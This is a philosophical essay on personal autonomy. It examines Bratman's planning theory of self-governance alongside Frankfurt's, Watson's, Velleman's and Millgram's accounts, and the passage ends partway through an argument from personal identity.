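# Ideally autonomous agency: judging whether, and how far, an agent governs itself over time

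## Desires, plans and policies: what is being judged

In the philosophy of action, autonomy means self-governance. An agent is autonomous when its own standpoint directs what it does. In the more familiar political sense, a people that claims autonomy denies outsiders the authority to rule it. A person can make the same claim about her own life and still not govern herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares someone who fails to govern herself to a political leader who holds office but has no real power. An addiction, for example, may move her even though nobody else has the authority to decide what she does.

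Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, developed one detailed account of what self-governance requires, drawing on earlier work by Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt had tried to explain self-governance through a person's attitudes towards her own desires. Bratman came to the subject from the study of intention. Stone, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, dates Bratman's planning theory of intention to the early 1980s. The theory was the subject of Bratman's first book, in 1987, and he later used plans and standing policies to explain self-governance. On an account of this kind, an ideally autonomous agent fully meets every condition for self-governance.

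### One lunch, three descriptions

At breakfast a woman reads a taco shop's menu online and decides to have an avocado burrito for lunch. At noon she walks to the shop and orders it. This case, from Nefsky and Tenenbaum's *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, can be described in at least three ways. She acted on a desire for a burrito and a belief that the shop sold them. She also carried out a plan she had made that morning. For the third description, we need to add that she has given up meat, that the shop's pork smells very good, and that she wants her liking for pork to count for nothing when she chooses. If she still orders the avocado, it is natural to say that she directed her own action and did not just follow her strongest desire at the counter.

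All of this can be true of the same lunch. Whether something is an action and whether the agent governs it are separate questions. Wanting and believing are enough to make the walk an action, something the woman did for a purpose, unlike a sneeze, but they are not enough to show that she governed it. A man who hates his addiction may still go out to buy heroin, picking a route, bringing the money and avoiding the police. He acts skilfully, yet addiction, like brainwashing, is a stock example of failing to govern oneself. Having a plan is not enough to show self-government either. If the woman is simply abiding by the morning's decision, Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out, her earlier self seems to be in control.

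The two questions are hard to keep apart. Only the agent can initiate her own actions, so whatever moves her to act seems to do so with her authority, and it is unclear how one of her own motives could be external to her. Unlike a president whose army dictates the laws, an addict has no second party imposing its will on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that explaining how an agent's motives can overpower her also means explaining what makes a motive external to her standpoint. Judging whether someone governs herself therefore depends on a view about which of her attitudes represent her standpoint, and forming that view requires knowing what kinds of attitude there are.

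### The elements of action

Everyday explanations of conduct mention several elements of action, the states that together lead someone to act. In *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2005), Bratman gives examples: someone raises her arm because she wants to warn a friend, works on a chapter because she plans to finish her book, or helps a stranger because she knows that it is right. These states differ most visibly in what happens when they conflict.

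A desire is a state that inclines an agent towards bringing something about. Cravings, wishes and aversions are all desires. As Bratman notes in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* (2016), people often desire things that cannot both happen, or desire an end without desiring the means to it. This need not be a fault in them. A value judgement is a verdict that something is worth doing, or better than the alternatives. Someone can judge that an evening run would be best without desiring it or deciding to go.

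To intend something is to have settled on doing it. Intending differs from expecting, since the woman may expect to be sleepy at three o'clock without intending to be. It also differs from having an end, which *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes as roughly a concern for something that is not merely instrumental. Someone who intends to buy a train ticket usually doesn't have buying it as an end. People also commonly have ends that they know they cannot all achieve, which would be a fault if those ends were intentions.

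A plan is an intention, or a connected set of intentions, that organises what an agent does over time. Larger plans contain smaller ones. A policy is a general intention to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of situation arises. For example, the decision to have the burrito today belongs to a plan, while the decision not to buy meat is a policy.

A standpoint is the set of attitudes that settles where the agent stands on a practical question. Frankfurt was looking for "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands". Philosophers disagree about which attitudes a standpoint consists of. Some choose the agent's highest-order desires, meaning desires about which of her other desires should move her, and others choose her value judgements. Bratman holds that the standpoints of people who plan contain plans and general policies, including policies about how much weight to give various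 considerations in deliberation.

### How plans work

A purposive agent acts to bring about what it wants, based on what it believes. A planning agent does this too, and also settles some of its future conduct in advance. Humans plan, but "not all goal-directed agents are planning agents", as Bratman writes in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022). Humans also do some things outside any plan, such as scratching an itch.

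Bratman illustrates the theory with someone who decides to visit his sister in Boston next month. The decision settles where he will go, so he can stop weighing Boston against other places. It also gives him the problem of how to get there, so he must think about airline tickets. And it removes conflicting options from consideration, such as a ticket to Paris for the same days. He leaves open how he will get from the airport to his sister's house. Plans are normally partial in this way because people have limited capacity to work out details in advance and limited knowledge of future conditions. Bratman (2014), in a set of lecture slides, adds that plans also resist reconsideration and guide action when the time arrives.

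Plans can do this work only if the planner keeps them in some order, and Bratman's theory includes norms that say what order.

- Consistency: the agent's plans should fit together, and fit with its beliefs, so that as far as it knows it could carry all of them out. The traveller breaks this norm if he books the Paris weekend while still intending to be in Boston.
- Means-end coherence: the agent should settle in good time on the means that it believes a plan requires. The traveller breaks this norm if the day of departure arrives, he still intends to go, and he has done nothing about getting there.
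- Stability: the agent should not keep reopening a settled question when it has learned nothing new. The traveller breaks this norm if he asks himself every evening whether to go at all.

He breaks none of them if he cancels because his sister has fallen ill. Consistency comes with a further requirement, which Bratman calls agglomerativity. Roughly, someone who intends one thing and also intends another should be able to intend both together. So the traveller can't defend his bookings by saying that each makes sense on its own.

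Philosophers disagree about why anyone should obey these norms. Bratman observes that it can seem better to pursue one's ends through inconsistent intentions, and that it is not obvious what is wrong with neglecting the means to an end one has no good reason to pursue. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have described norms of this kind as a myth, and Kolodny has asked whether the concern for coherence is more than a taste for psychic tidiness. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman replies that the general usefulness of planning cannot fully explain why the norms have force in each particular case. He argues that they also track conditions of a planning agent's self-governance, and that this completes the explanation. In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero reconstructs the argument as saying that governing oneself requires having a place where one stands, which someone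 with inconsistent or incoherent intentions lacks. Brunero then raises two objections to defending the norms this way.

Someone judging a case can rely on a weaker claim than the one Bratman is trying to prove. It is enough that the traveller with two bookings has no settled position on where to be that weekend that could direct him. She need not believe that he is irrational or that he has a reason to be consistent. The weaker claim seems considerably easier to accept, and it makes the norms useful as a diagnostic even to someone who doubts that they bind anyone. Bratman suggests something similar in less technical remarks to Stanford News (2018), where he says that fitting plans together coherently, consistently and stably is part of having unified thinking about what one is doing.

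Another objection, from cognitive science, is that the theory misdescribes how people think. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, attributes two claims to Bratman: that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it switches the person from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The abstract holds that reinforcement learning, a family of computational models in which agents make choices and observe the outcomes, casts doubt on both. Actual deliberation may well be messier than the two claims suggest. But Bratman's own recent statements allow that people keep weighing reasons after they adopt a partial plan, within the limits it sets. The tests of self-governance require only that settled plans constrain what the agent goes on to consider, not that the stages come in a fixed order.

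Bratman treats planning as one of three central features of human agency. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he says that adult humans "in a broadly modern world" are purposive agents who also reflect on their motivation, form prior plans and policies that organise what they do, and see themselves as agents who persist through time and who begin, develop and finish projects. The woman at the taco shop has all three features in a small way: she has a view about her liking for pork, she decided in advance, and she thinks of the person who chose at breakfast and the person who eats at noon as herself. Bratman also requires a theory of action to make clear how such creatures could be fully part of the ordinary order of causes and effects, and this requirement shapes the rest of his account.

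### No governor inside

Bratman holds that an explanation of self-governance must appeal only to how the agent's attitudes function. It may not rely on "a little person in the head" who surveys the agent's desires and decides which ones the agent will act on. He calls explanations that meet this requirement "nonhomuncular" (a homunculus is a little man). Some of the attitudes may be about other attitudes, as when the woman wants her liking for pork not to move her, but they are still states in her psychology and not a further person who has them.

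The reason for the ban is that if an inner person did the governing, we would have to ask whether that person governs itself, which is the original question again. *On Being Some One* also observes that close inspection of the brain finds networks of neurons that regulate the body's movements, but no indivisible self that receives signals from the senses and directs the limbs. It concludes that self-governance is a type of dynamical organisation.

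Some philosophers would reject this account. They hold that an agent does not govern herself if causes beyond her control fully explain what she does, however well her attitudes fit together. Bratman's project assumes that some arrangement of plans and policies is enough for self-governance. If he is right, a judge has to find out how the agent's attitudes are organised and whether that organisation produces her behaviour. Failing to find a separate inner controller would not be evidence that she doesn't govern herself.

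### The ideally autonomous agent

An ideally autonomous agent makes plans and keeps to them unless it finds reason to change. It has attitudes towards its own motives, and some of its policies concern which desires to treat as reasons in deliberation and how much weight to give them. These policies agree with one another and are effective, so a craving that they give no weight does not move the agent to act. They are also the agent's own, in some sense in which a policy secretly implanted by someone else might not be. And they connect its conduct over time, so that what it does on Friday carries out what it decided on Monday, or departs from it for a reason. Probably no actual person fully meets this description. It is a limiting case, useful for asking how far an actual agent is from it and in which respects. Bratman allows for such differences of degree when he says that certain breaks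 in an agent's plans diminish the extent of its self-governance over time.

The questions to put to an actual agent come in a natural order.

1. Does it act for purposes at all, and does it plan?
2. Does it take sides among its own desires?
3. Do standing policies govern what it does, or does it merely have them?
4. When its attitudes conflict, does it still have a settled standpoint?
5. Does its self-government hold over time?
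6. Where did its policies come from, and do they answer to reasons?

It is pointless to ask whether an agent's policies survive a year if it has none, or whether they respond to reasons if they don't affect what it does. The question about origins and reasons, unlike the others, comes from critics of accounts that make autonomy purely a matter of harmony among the agent's attitudes. On those accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it doesn't matter how the agent came by its attitudes or whether they are well informed.

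Bratman offers one model of self-governance and does not claim that it is the only way to achieve it. In writing about people who act together, he calls his method a "strategy of sufficiency" because he describes conditions that are enough for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary. He similarly allows that, for a single person acting over time, less demanding states might sometimes serve the same function as the elaborate intentions in his model. De Mello Ribeiro, in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, goes further and argues that an agent may be autonomous without any policies about which desires are to count. So an agent that meets every condition in Bratman's model has a strong claim to govern itself, but failing one shows only that the agent lacks one known means of doing so. Before concluding that such an agent does not govern itself, a judge should check whether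 something else in its psychology serves the same function.

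## Does the agent take sides among its own desires?

The woman at the taco shop likes pork but wants that liking to have no influence on what she chooses. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that the capacity to take a stand of this kind on one's own desires is essential to being a person. Gary Watson, who reprinted the essay in his anthology *Free Will* (1982), was also one of its first critics, and their dispute still shapes the subject.

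### Desires about desires

Frankfurt starts from first-order desires, which are desires to do something or to refrain from it. A person can have a first-order desire without knowing it, or while wanting something else much more. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act, or would move him if he acted, so a person's will can differ from his intention. If a man has decided to stay at his desk but a stronger wish for a drink takes him to the pub, the wish for a drink is his will.

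A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug himself, because he believes that knowing what the craving is like would help him treat them better. But he has no wish to take the drug, and he might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving starts. So we can't tell from his second-order desire which desire he wants to act on.

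Frankfurt was more interested in a special case, the second-order volition, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. For example, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one he acts on. Unlike the physician, he must already have the first-order desire, because he could not coherently want it to move him if he lacked it.

Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and says adults can be wanton some of the time. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, and may put off satisfying one desire because it conflicts with another, but he does not care which of his desires moves him. For Frankfurt, someone who forms second-order volitions is a person even if he forms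 them capriciously or on grounds that have nothing to do with morality.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt tests the proposal on three men with the same addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. He asks whether each man's will is free, meaning that the man is free to have the will he wants. He also asks whether each man takes the drug of his own free will. This requires less, only that he is moved by a desire he wants to be moved by, and that this desire is his will because he wants it to be.

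Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to abstain should determine what he does. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but he takes the drug every time. His will is not free, because it is not the will he wants, and he does not take the drug of his own free will. The craving is literally his, but by siding with the desire to abstain he makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the craving. Frankfurt uses this to explain the puzzling idea that one of a person's own motives can be external to him.

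The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Frankfurt doesn't call him neutral, since that would suggest that he has compared the desires and finds them equally acceptable. He lacks free will only by default, because there is no other will that he wants and fails to have.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it. The craving moves him both because he is physiologically addicted and because he has a second-order volition that it move him.

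Frankfurt's verdict on the willing addict seems reasonable about responsibility, but it is less clear that this man governs himself. His standpoint favours taking the drug, yet if he changed his mind he would go on taking it as an unwilling addict, so a person's standpoint may agree with their conduct without directing it.

The unwilling addict's struggle may also mislead a judge into thinking that second-order volitions always involve effort, which Frankfurt warns against. Some people who want to be kind are naturally moved by kindness, without forethought or self-control. A calm agent may therefore have taken sides as firmly as one who struggles.

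### What makes the higher desire one's own?

Suppose the unwilling addict's desire to abstain is his own because he has a second-order volition in its favour. That volition is another of his mental states, so we can ask what makes it his own. If it is his own because a third-order desire endorses it, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end. If the series stops, the highest attitude is his own without being endorsed, and it is then unclear why the desire to abstain needed endorsement.

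Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, makes this objection without relying on an infinite series. On Frankfurt's proposal, someone who sides with one desire against another has a volition of some order *n* in favour of the first and none above order *n* − 1 in favour of the second. Watson asks why a desire's order should matter. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds another competing desire. An addict might want his desire to abstain to win, also want his craving to win, and not care which of these wants prevails. He would then be a wanton with regard to his second-order desires. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson adds that higher-order desires have no special authority unless the agent identifies with them. If so, Frankfurt cannot use them to explain what identifying with a desire is.

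Bratman calls what is missing agential authority, which an attitude has when its guidance of action counts as guidance by the agent. Frankfurt had seen part of the difficulty in 1971. He agreed that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and thought that someone who kept forming desires of higher and higher orders would tend to destroy himself as a person. But he held that a person can end the series non-arbitrarily by making a decisive commitment. If a man wants without reservation or conflict to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, and someone asks whether he also wants to want this, he can properly insist that the question doesn't arise. His commitment, Frankfurt says, "resounds" through all the higher orders.

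Watson thinks this reply either fails or gives up the original proposal. If being decisive just means refusing to consider any higher-order desires, it is arbitrary, since a stubborn person can refuse too. If it means more than that, the commitment explains how the agent takes sides, whatever its place in the hierarchy. And people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without first forming a desire about their desires. The first half of the objection loses its force if the person has excellent grounds for stopping where he does, although such grounds are not part of Frankfurt's account. The second half still applies, so it seems to me more damaging.

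Frankfurt later added the condition that the agent be satisfied with the higher-order desire. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe this as having no aversion to the desire at any still higher level. This stops the regress, because an absence of aversion is not a further attitude that must itself be shown to be hers. But the condition is too easy to meet. She may have no aversion because she has never thought about the matter or is too worn out to object. Watson's second-order wanton has no third-order attitudes, so he would count as satisfied with both of his conflicting wants. Sayre-McCord and Smith report that many philosophers find the condition insufficient because an unopposed higher-order desire may still be arbitrary or unrelated to what the agent values.

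Frankfurt's view changed again in the 2000s. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, explains that Frankfurt came to treat love as the clearest example of identification. Someone who loves another person cannot help caring about that person's interests, and the love limits what she can will. The series of higher-order desires can then end in something she cannot simply choose to change. But the unwilling addict cannot help his craving either. To separate the two cases, Frankfurt has to show that the limits love sets express where the lover stands, and her inability to change them isn't enough to show that.

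*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts the structural approach, which looks at how an agent's attitudes are arranged at present, with a procedural approach. It attributes the first to Frankfurt and Bratman and the second to Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. It doubts that either can make sense of how people claim autonomy, dispute it and settle the dispute, because both treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter rather than a practical one. This is a reasonable warning to anyone who has to judge a case, but they would still need evidence about the agent, since the parties to a dispute would have to point to something in her conduct or attitudes.

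### Desiring and valuing

Watson proposes that an agent's standpoint consists of what she values. To value something is, in part, to think it good, and people often desire what they do not think good at all. His examples are a mother who suddenly feels like drowning her screaming child at bath time and a losing squash player who wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. Both want to do something in which they see no merit, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh.

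The same split can occur with a lasting desire. A man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil doesn't regard them as a reason to act, and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Another man, who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, may think he is giving up something valuable. Both men abstain, but only the first has disowned his desire. More commonly, a person values what she desires, but desires it more strongly than its value to her justifies.

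Watson uses these cases to distinguish two systems. An agent's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead to her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that she held a value if it never inclined her to do anything. She acts freely to the extent that what determines her judgements also determines her actions. A kleptomaniac does not steal freely, because his desire to steal operates independently of his judgement about whether to steal.

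This reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. Watson observes that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to be effective. If the woman at the taco shop thinks that eating meat is wrong, that judgement gives her a reason to order the avocado and a reason to want her liking for pork not to move her. Her second-order volition follows from a judgement about what to eat. I think Watson is right about most ordinary decisions. Frankfurt's picture fits better where the desire itself is the problem, as it is for someone trying to give up heroin.

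It can be hard to find out what an agent values. Watson suggests looking at the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life, though he admits that few people have anything so articulate. He also describes two ways someone judging her values could be misled. A strong desire can influence a person's judgement while it lasts, so that she sincerely calls its object worthwhile tonight and denies it tomorrow. Upbringing can also leave people with attitudes that sound like values. A man may feel that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, although he sees no justification for staying married. Watson counts neither this aversion nor hunger as a value.

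A regress seems to threaten here as well, since we can ask what makes a value the agent's own. Watson answers that an agent cannot coherently dissociate herself from all her values at once. She can reject some only from the standpoint of others, so rejecting them all would leave her no standpoint. This ends the regress better than a decision to stop does. But the argument applies to her values as a whole, not to any particular one, so a judge who has found one of her values cannot yet be sure that she stands behind it.

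Huckleberry Finn is a harder case for Watson. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes that Jim is another person's property and that helping him escape makes things worse, but he helps him anyway. On Watson's account, Huck's action looks unfree. Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that Huck acts freely because he is responding to good evidence of the humanity he shares with Jim. But they think autonomy, unlike freedom, requires acting on one's values. On their view, Huck acts freely but not autonomously, so the case counts against Watson's account of free action but doesn't show that Watson is wrong about self-governance.

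### An attitude that the agent cannot disown

David Velleman thinks that an agent can be alienated even from her values. In a 1992 paper, he describes the general problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in *Agency and Alienation*, an essay critical of his approach). Philosophers commonly explain an action by citing a desire and a belief that together caused the agent's movements. Velleman thinks this explanation is adequate for someone who injects heroin against her better judgement, or who later says that her resentment was speaking, not her. But he thinks it leaves something out when an agent acts in the full sense, because it mentions only states within her and not her own part in what happened.

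Velleman wants to fill the gap without adding an inner person. He looks for an attitude that does what we normally credit the agent with doing, which is reviewing her motives and reinforcing some of them. Whenever a motive is reviewed, the agent conducts the review and may reject the motive, so an attitude that could itself be reviewed cannot play her part. This rules out second-order volitions and particular values.

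His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons, where a reason is something that makes an action intelligible to the person who does it. In Ward's summary, an agent is a system with a drive to act in ways that make sense to itself. This might end the regress because someone who asks whether she should go along with her desire to act for reasons is already looking for a reason, so the desire is already motivating her.

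But there are two desires here, and neither seems both essential to agency and able to settle which of an agent's other desires it sides with. One is the desire to act for some reason or other. Perhaps no agent can lose it and remain an agent, but it doesn't favor any of the agent's other desires. Going to his dealer makes sense to the unwilling addict, given his craving, but so would staying at home. The other is the desire to act for the best reasons, which would favor some desires over others, but people can lose it and remain agents. Velleman's condition may therefore identify what it takes to be an agent at all, but a judge can't use it to determine which desires a particular agent sides with.

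*Agency and Alienation* rejects the problem itself. It imagines Jane, who receives a complete account of the nerve impulses involved in raising an arm, with no mention of the organism in which they occur. She will not find anyone raising an arm in that account. The essay concludes that Velleman creates the problem by describing action as a chain of states and events and then looking for the agent among them, when the agent is the human being who acts. This may be right about what an agent is. But a judge would still have to distinguish the addict from someone who takes a drug by choice, since both are human beings who act, and the essay accepts that people can be alienated from what they do. Bratman still looks for an attitude that settles where the agent stands, but he requires less of it than Velleman does. For Bratman, it is a policy that she could disown but does not, and it has authority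 because it organises her conduct over time.

### Owned desires and autonomous ones

Sayre-McCord and Smith make two objections to the hierarchical account that do not depend on the regress. The first is that it does not extend to beliefs. We can ask whether a belief is really someone's own, just as we can with a desire. But saying that a belief is hers because she wants to have it and wants it to guide her actions sounds more like wishful thinking. Requiring her to believe that she has the belief and that it leads her to act does not help either, because people hold beliefs without realising it, and many beliefs have little to do with action.

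This objection has limited force against Frankfurt, who set out to explain freedom of the will and might be content to leave beliefs to a different theory. It matters more if the same feature explains ownership of both beliefs and desires, as Sayre-McCord and Smith think it does. They distinguish how strongly someone holds an attitude at a given time from how stable it is under experience, new information and reflection. A mother may be equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but almost nothing would change her mind about her son. The belief about her son is characteristic of her, and on their account that is what makes it her own. They treat desires in the same way. A student who comes home from college first as a vegetarian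 socialist, then as a vegan communist, then as a liberal who eats shellfish has had strong desires on each visit, but so far none of them has been distinctively hers.

The other objection is that the hierarchical account confuses the desires an agent actually owns with those she would have to own to be autonomous. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire to get drunk. That desire may still be a central part of who she is, and she could not honestly deny this. A man with stable racist beliefs doesn't get rid of them by disavowing them. But stability doesn't show that an attitude is good, or that its owner is autonomous when she acts on it. Addiction, childhood trauma and wishful thinking can all produce very stable attitudes. Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that autonomy requires acting on one's values and having values that respond to one's reasons.

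They concede that Frankfurt may instead have captured when a person *willingly* owns a desire. That concession removes much of the disagreement about the unwilling addict. His craving is his own in the sense that an accurate description of him would include it, but not in the sense that matters for self-governance, because he does not endorse it. A judge needs to keep these senses apart, because both defenders ("that wasn't really her") and accusers ("that is just what she's like") can exploit the confusion.

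### What a judge may conclude

If a judge has good evidence that the woman at the taco shop wants her liking for pork not to move her, he may conclude that she is not a wanton about this desire and that it matters to her whether she orders the pork. If she then eats it, he has some reason to call this a lapse by her own standards and not merely a change of appetite.

He can't yet conclude that the attitude reflects where she stands. It might be a mood brought on by last night's documentary, or a leftover from a strict upbringing that she no longer sees any point in. To find out, he could ask whether she would defend it when calm and not hungry, and whether it fits with the other things she thinks are worth doing. It also helps to know how long she has had it, although her liking for pork may well be older.

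Even if he finds no such attitude, she may still have taken sides. She may have judged that eating animals is wrong without ever thinking about her liking for pork. On Watson's account, that judgement can express her standpoint, and Sayre-McCord and Smith agree that someone can value a course of action without any attitude towards her own desires.

Finally, he needs to know whether the attitude affected what she did. If the shop had sold out of pork, or she had wanted avocado that day, she would have ordered the same burrito even without the attitude.

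## Do standing policies govern what it does?

In essays published between 2000 and 2005 and collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Bratman argues that a person governs herself when standing policies about her own desires guide her deliberation. He thinks such policies can both shape what she does and settle where she stands. They have authority, in his view, because they help to make her one person over time.

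### What a self-governing policy settles

Most policies concern conduct. *Planes, autonomía y jerarquía* (Gaitán Torres, 2009), a review of Bratman's book, gives the examples of fastening one's seat belt on every car journey and leaving no work for after dinner. A self-governing policy concerns deliberation. It is a general intention to give certain desires, or the things desired, a certain weight as reasons, or no weight at all. If the woman at the taco shop has such a policy about pork, she intends to give her liking for it no weight whenever she chooses what to eat, rather than merely wishing to be free of it.

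In *Segmented Agency*, Elijah Millgram (2013) compares this to a hiring committee that settles its criteria before reading any applications. The committee might decide that an applicant's field will count for a great deal, that affirmative action will only break ties, and that rank won't count at all. The tie-breaking rule shows that such policies need not set weights, because no assignment of weights exactly represents a kind of reason that matters only when the others leave a tie. Bratman accepts this, although most of his examples concern weights.

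Frankfurt's second-order volitions were about which desire moves the agent. Gaitán Torres gives part of the explanation for why the policies should instead be about reasons, using the case of an addict who adopts a policy of letting his craving determine what he does whenever withdrawal becomes severe. The addict acts on a general intention about his own desire, yet he may regard the craving as no reason at all to take the drug. He has only arranged when to give in. For Bratman, an agent directs an action when her motives are unified and organised enough to guide it, and she governs it when her view of what justifies the action also helps to guide it. The addict's policy doesn't involve any such view of what justifies taking the drug.

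Bratman also uses these policies to explain identification and valuing. In his account, a person identifies with a desire when she has a suitable policy of giving it a role in her deliberation. She values something when she desires it and has a suitable policy of treating that desire as a justification for acting.

### Five conditions, and how a policy can fail each

Having such a policy is not enough, because the policy must also meet the conditions that Millgram gathers from Bratman's essays. Each condition is easiest to understand through a case that fails only that condition.

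The policy has to be effective, which means that the agent's deliberation and choices comply with it because she has it. Suppose a man sincerely resolves to give no weight to wishes to get back at his friends. A friend then mocks him at a party. On the way home he compares possible acts of revenge just as he always did, and the best of them tempts him as much as ever, so his policy is ineffective. It would still be ineffective if he let the matter drop only because he was too tired to think about it, since his conduct would match the policy by luck.

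The next condition, transparency, is that a policy's content must state what the policy does in the agent's thinking. Millgram imagines someone who strictly follows a rule not to start writing until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his files. The rule's real function is to put off writing, perhaps for ever, but its content doesn't mention that. Gaitán Torres describes the requirement a little differently, as the agent having access to the policies she acts on. Neither version requires her to have the policy consciously in mind each time, and Millgram warns against reading that into the account.

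Bratman also requires the policy to be reflexive, meaning that it supports its own effectiveness. Millgram compares this to a department that requires a consensus for every procedural decision. This rule is itself a procedural decision, so it supports itself only if there is a consensus in its favour. For one person, the policy's content has to include its own role, roughly "give this desire weight, and do so because of this policy." A nurse might have a standing policy of giving great weight to patients' reports of pain. The policy guides her reliably, but it concerns only the reports, and nothing in it or elsewhere commits her to continuing to be guided by it. Her policy would fail only this condition. Bratman needs the condition to stop the regress of higher-order attitudes.

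The fourth condition excludes a policy that someone has merely for the benefit of having it. A company might offer an employee a monthly bonus for as long as he sincerely has a policy of treating its profits as a reason in his private life. Even if he acquires the policy and it governs what he does, he has it only for the bonus. This differs from the case of a man who ignores his wishes to retaliate because he gets on better with people when he does, since his benefit comes from acting as the policy directs rather than from having the policy.

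Millgram finds this condition hard to reconcile with the role Bratman gives policies. Value judgements often leave a choice open. Someone driving to San Francisco can take either of two highways, and if their merits don't settle which is better, she just has to pick one. Millgram thinks value judgements are even less likely to settle which policies about reasons a person should have. But then the person seems to adopt a policy because it is convenient to have one, which is close to what the condition forbids. He compares her to an academic who doesn't believe that candidates' strengths in history are irrelevant, but goes along with a department's resolution to ignore them.

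Part of this worry has an answer. Convenience may explain why the driver needs some route, but she isn't taking this one to earn a reward for intending to take it. The employee, by contrast, would happily give up his policy once the bonus stopped. It is harder to say whether people can take a policy seriously when they know they might as well have picked another. Perhaps they can once they have lived by it for some years and much else in their lives depends on it.

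### Satisfaction

The last condition is that the agent be satisfied with the policy. Bratman narrows Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction to mean that a self-governing policy does not conflict with the agent's other self-governing policies. On this definition, the mocked man can remain satisfied with his policy on a day when he would like to be less forgiving, because a passing desire is not a policy. But if he also has a policy of giving great weight to avenging any insult to his family, and the friend was mocking his brother, he is not satisfied with the first policy, because the two assign incompatible weights to the same wish.

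Millgram would add that one policy may undercut another without conflicting with it directly. Suppose a woman has a policy of ignoring gossip and favouring a certain course of action. Gossip then leads her to adopt a second policy that favours the same course. Under the first policy, she should not have adopted the second. On Bratman's definition she may still count as satisfied, and it seems right to amend the definition so that she doesn't.

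Christopher Evan Franklin argues that the condition is already too strong. His example, Kevin, is torn over whether to devote his summer to his family. Kevin then judges that this would be best, all things considered, and decides to do it because of that judgement. He seems to determine his own decision, yet his policies conflicted until that moment, so he was not satisfied with the policy behind the desire that won. Franklin says Bratman cannot reply that Kevin came to identify with the desire in deciding, because Bratman has to explain the decision by an attitude with which Kevin already identified. If the example succeeds, satisfaction may be part of a sufficient condition for self-governance, but a judge should not deny that Kevin governed himself merely because he lacked it.

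### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented, and nobody could measure a real person's wishes this precisely. Suppose the mocked man's wish to retaliate has strength 8 and his wish to keep his friend has strength 5. If nothing else affects the outcome, he retaliates. Now suppose he has a policy of giving the wish to retaliate no weight. If the policy is fully effective, that wish contributes 8 × 0 = 0 and the other still contributes 5, so he keeps his friend.

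A policy may also be only partly effective, leaving the wish some influence. He retaliates if 8 times the wish's remaining weight is more than 5, that is, if the weight is above 0.625.

| Weight the wish to retaliate keeps | What it contributes | Wish to keep the friend | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Keeps the friend |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Keeps the friend |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 5 | Retaliates |
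| 1 | 8 | 5 | Retaliates |

With a remaining weight of 0.7, the policy has reduced the influence of the wish for revenge but has not governed what he does. The row for 0.5 is more likely to mislead a judge, because the man acts as his policy requires and would have retaliated without it. But the policy succeeded only because the friendship mattered enough to him. Had his wish to keep the friend been 3 instead of 5, his wish for revenge, reduced to 4, would have been enough to make him retaliate. He would also have retaliated after a worse insult, since a wish for revenge of strength 20 still contributes 10 at half weight.

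One good outcome is weak evidence of how effective a policy is. A judge learns more from occasions when the desire it excludes is strong and little else opposes that desire. The person's deliberation is also evidence, because a policy can fail at two points. A man whose policy is not to count revenge as a reason may still count it while deliberating, or he may conclude that it is no reason and then send a spiteful message anyway.

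Effectiveness has another advantage as evidence, because a policy's effects show up in conduct over a series of cases, where other people can check them. Millgram points out that people often disown an action to excuse it, as when someone apologises for a rude remark by blaming drink. Such excuses are legitimate only if other people can check them, and it is hard to check a distinction that depends on subtle attitudes high in a private hierarchy.

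### The argument from personal identity

A policy might be effective and still be alien to the agent, so Bratman has to show that it has agential authority. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) treats this as a question of attributability, which asks what kind of functioning is enough for someone to count as engaging in full-blown agency.

Bratman's answer relies on a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke. Locke held that a person today is the same person as someone in the past because she has that person's memories. Recent versions of the view also count other psychological links, including the link between deciding to do something and later doing it.

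1. Self-governing policies are intentions with general content, and like other intentions they tend to persist once the agent has formed them.
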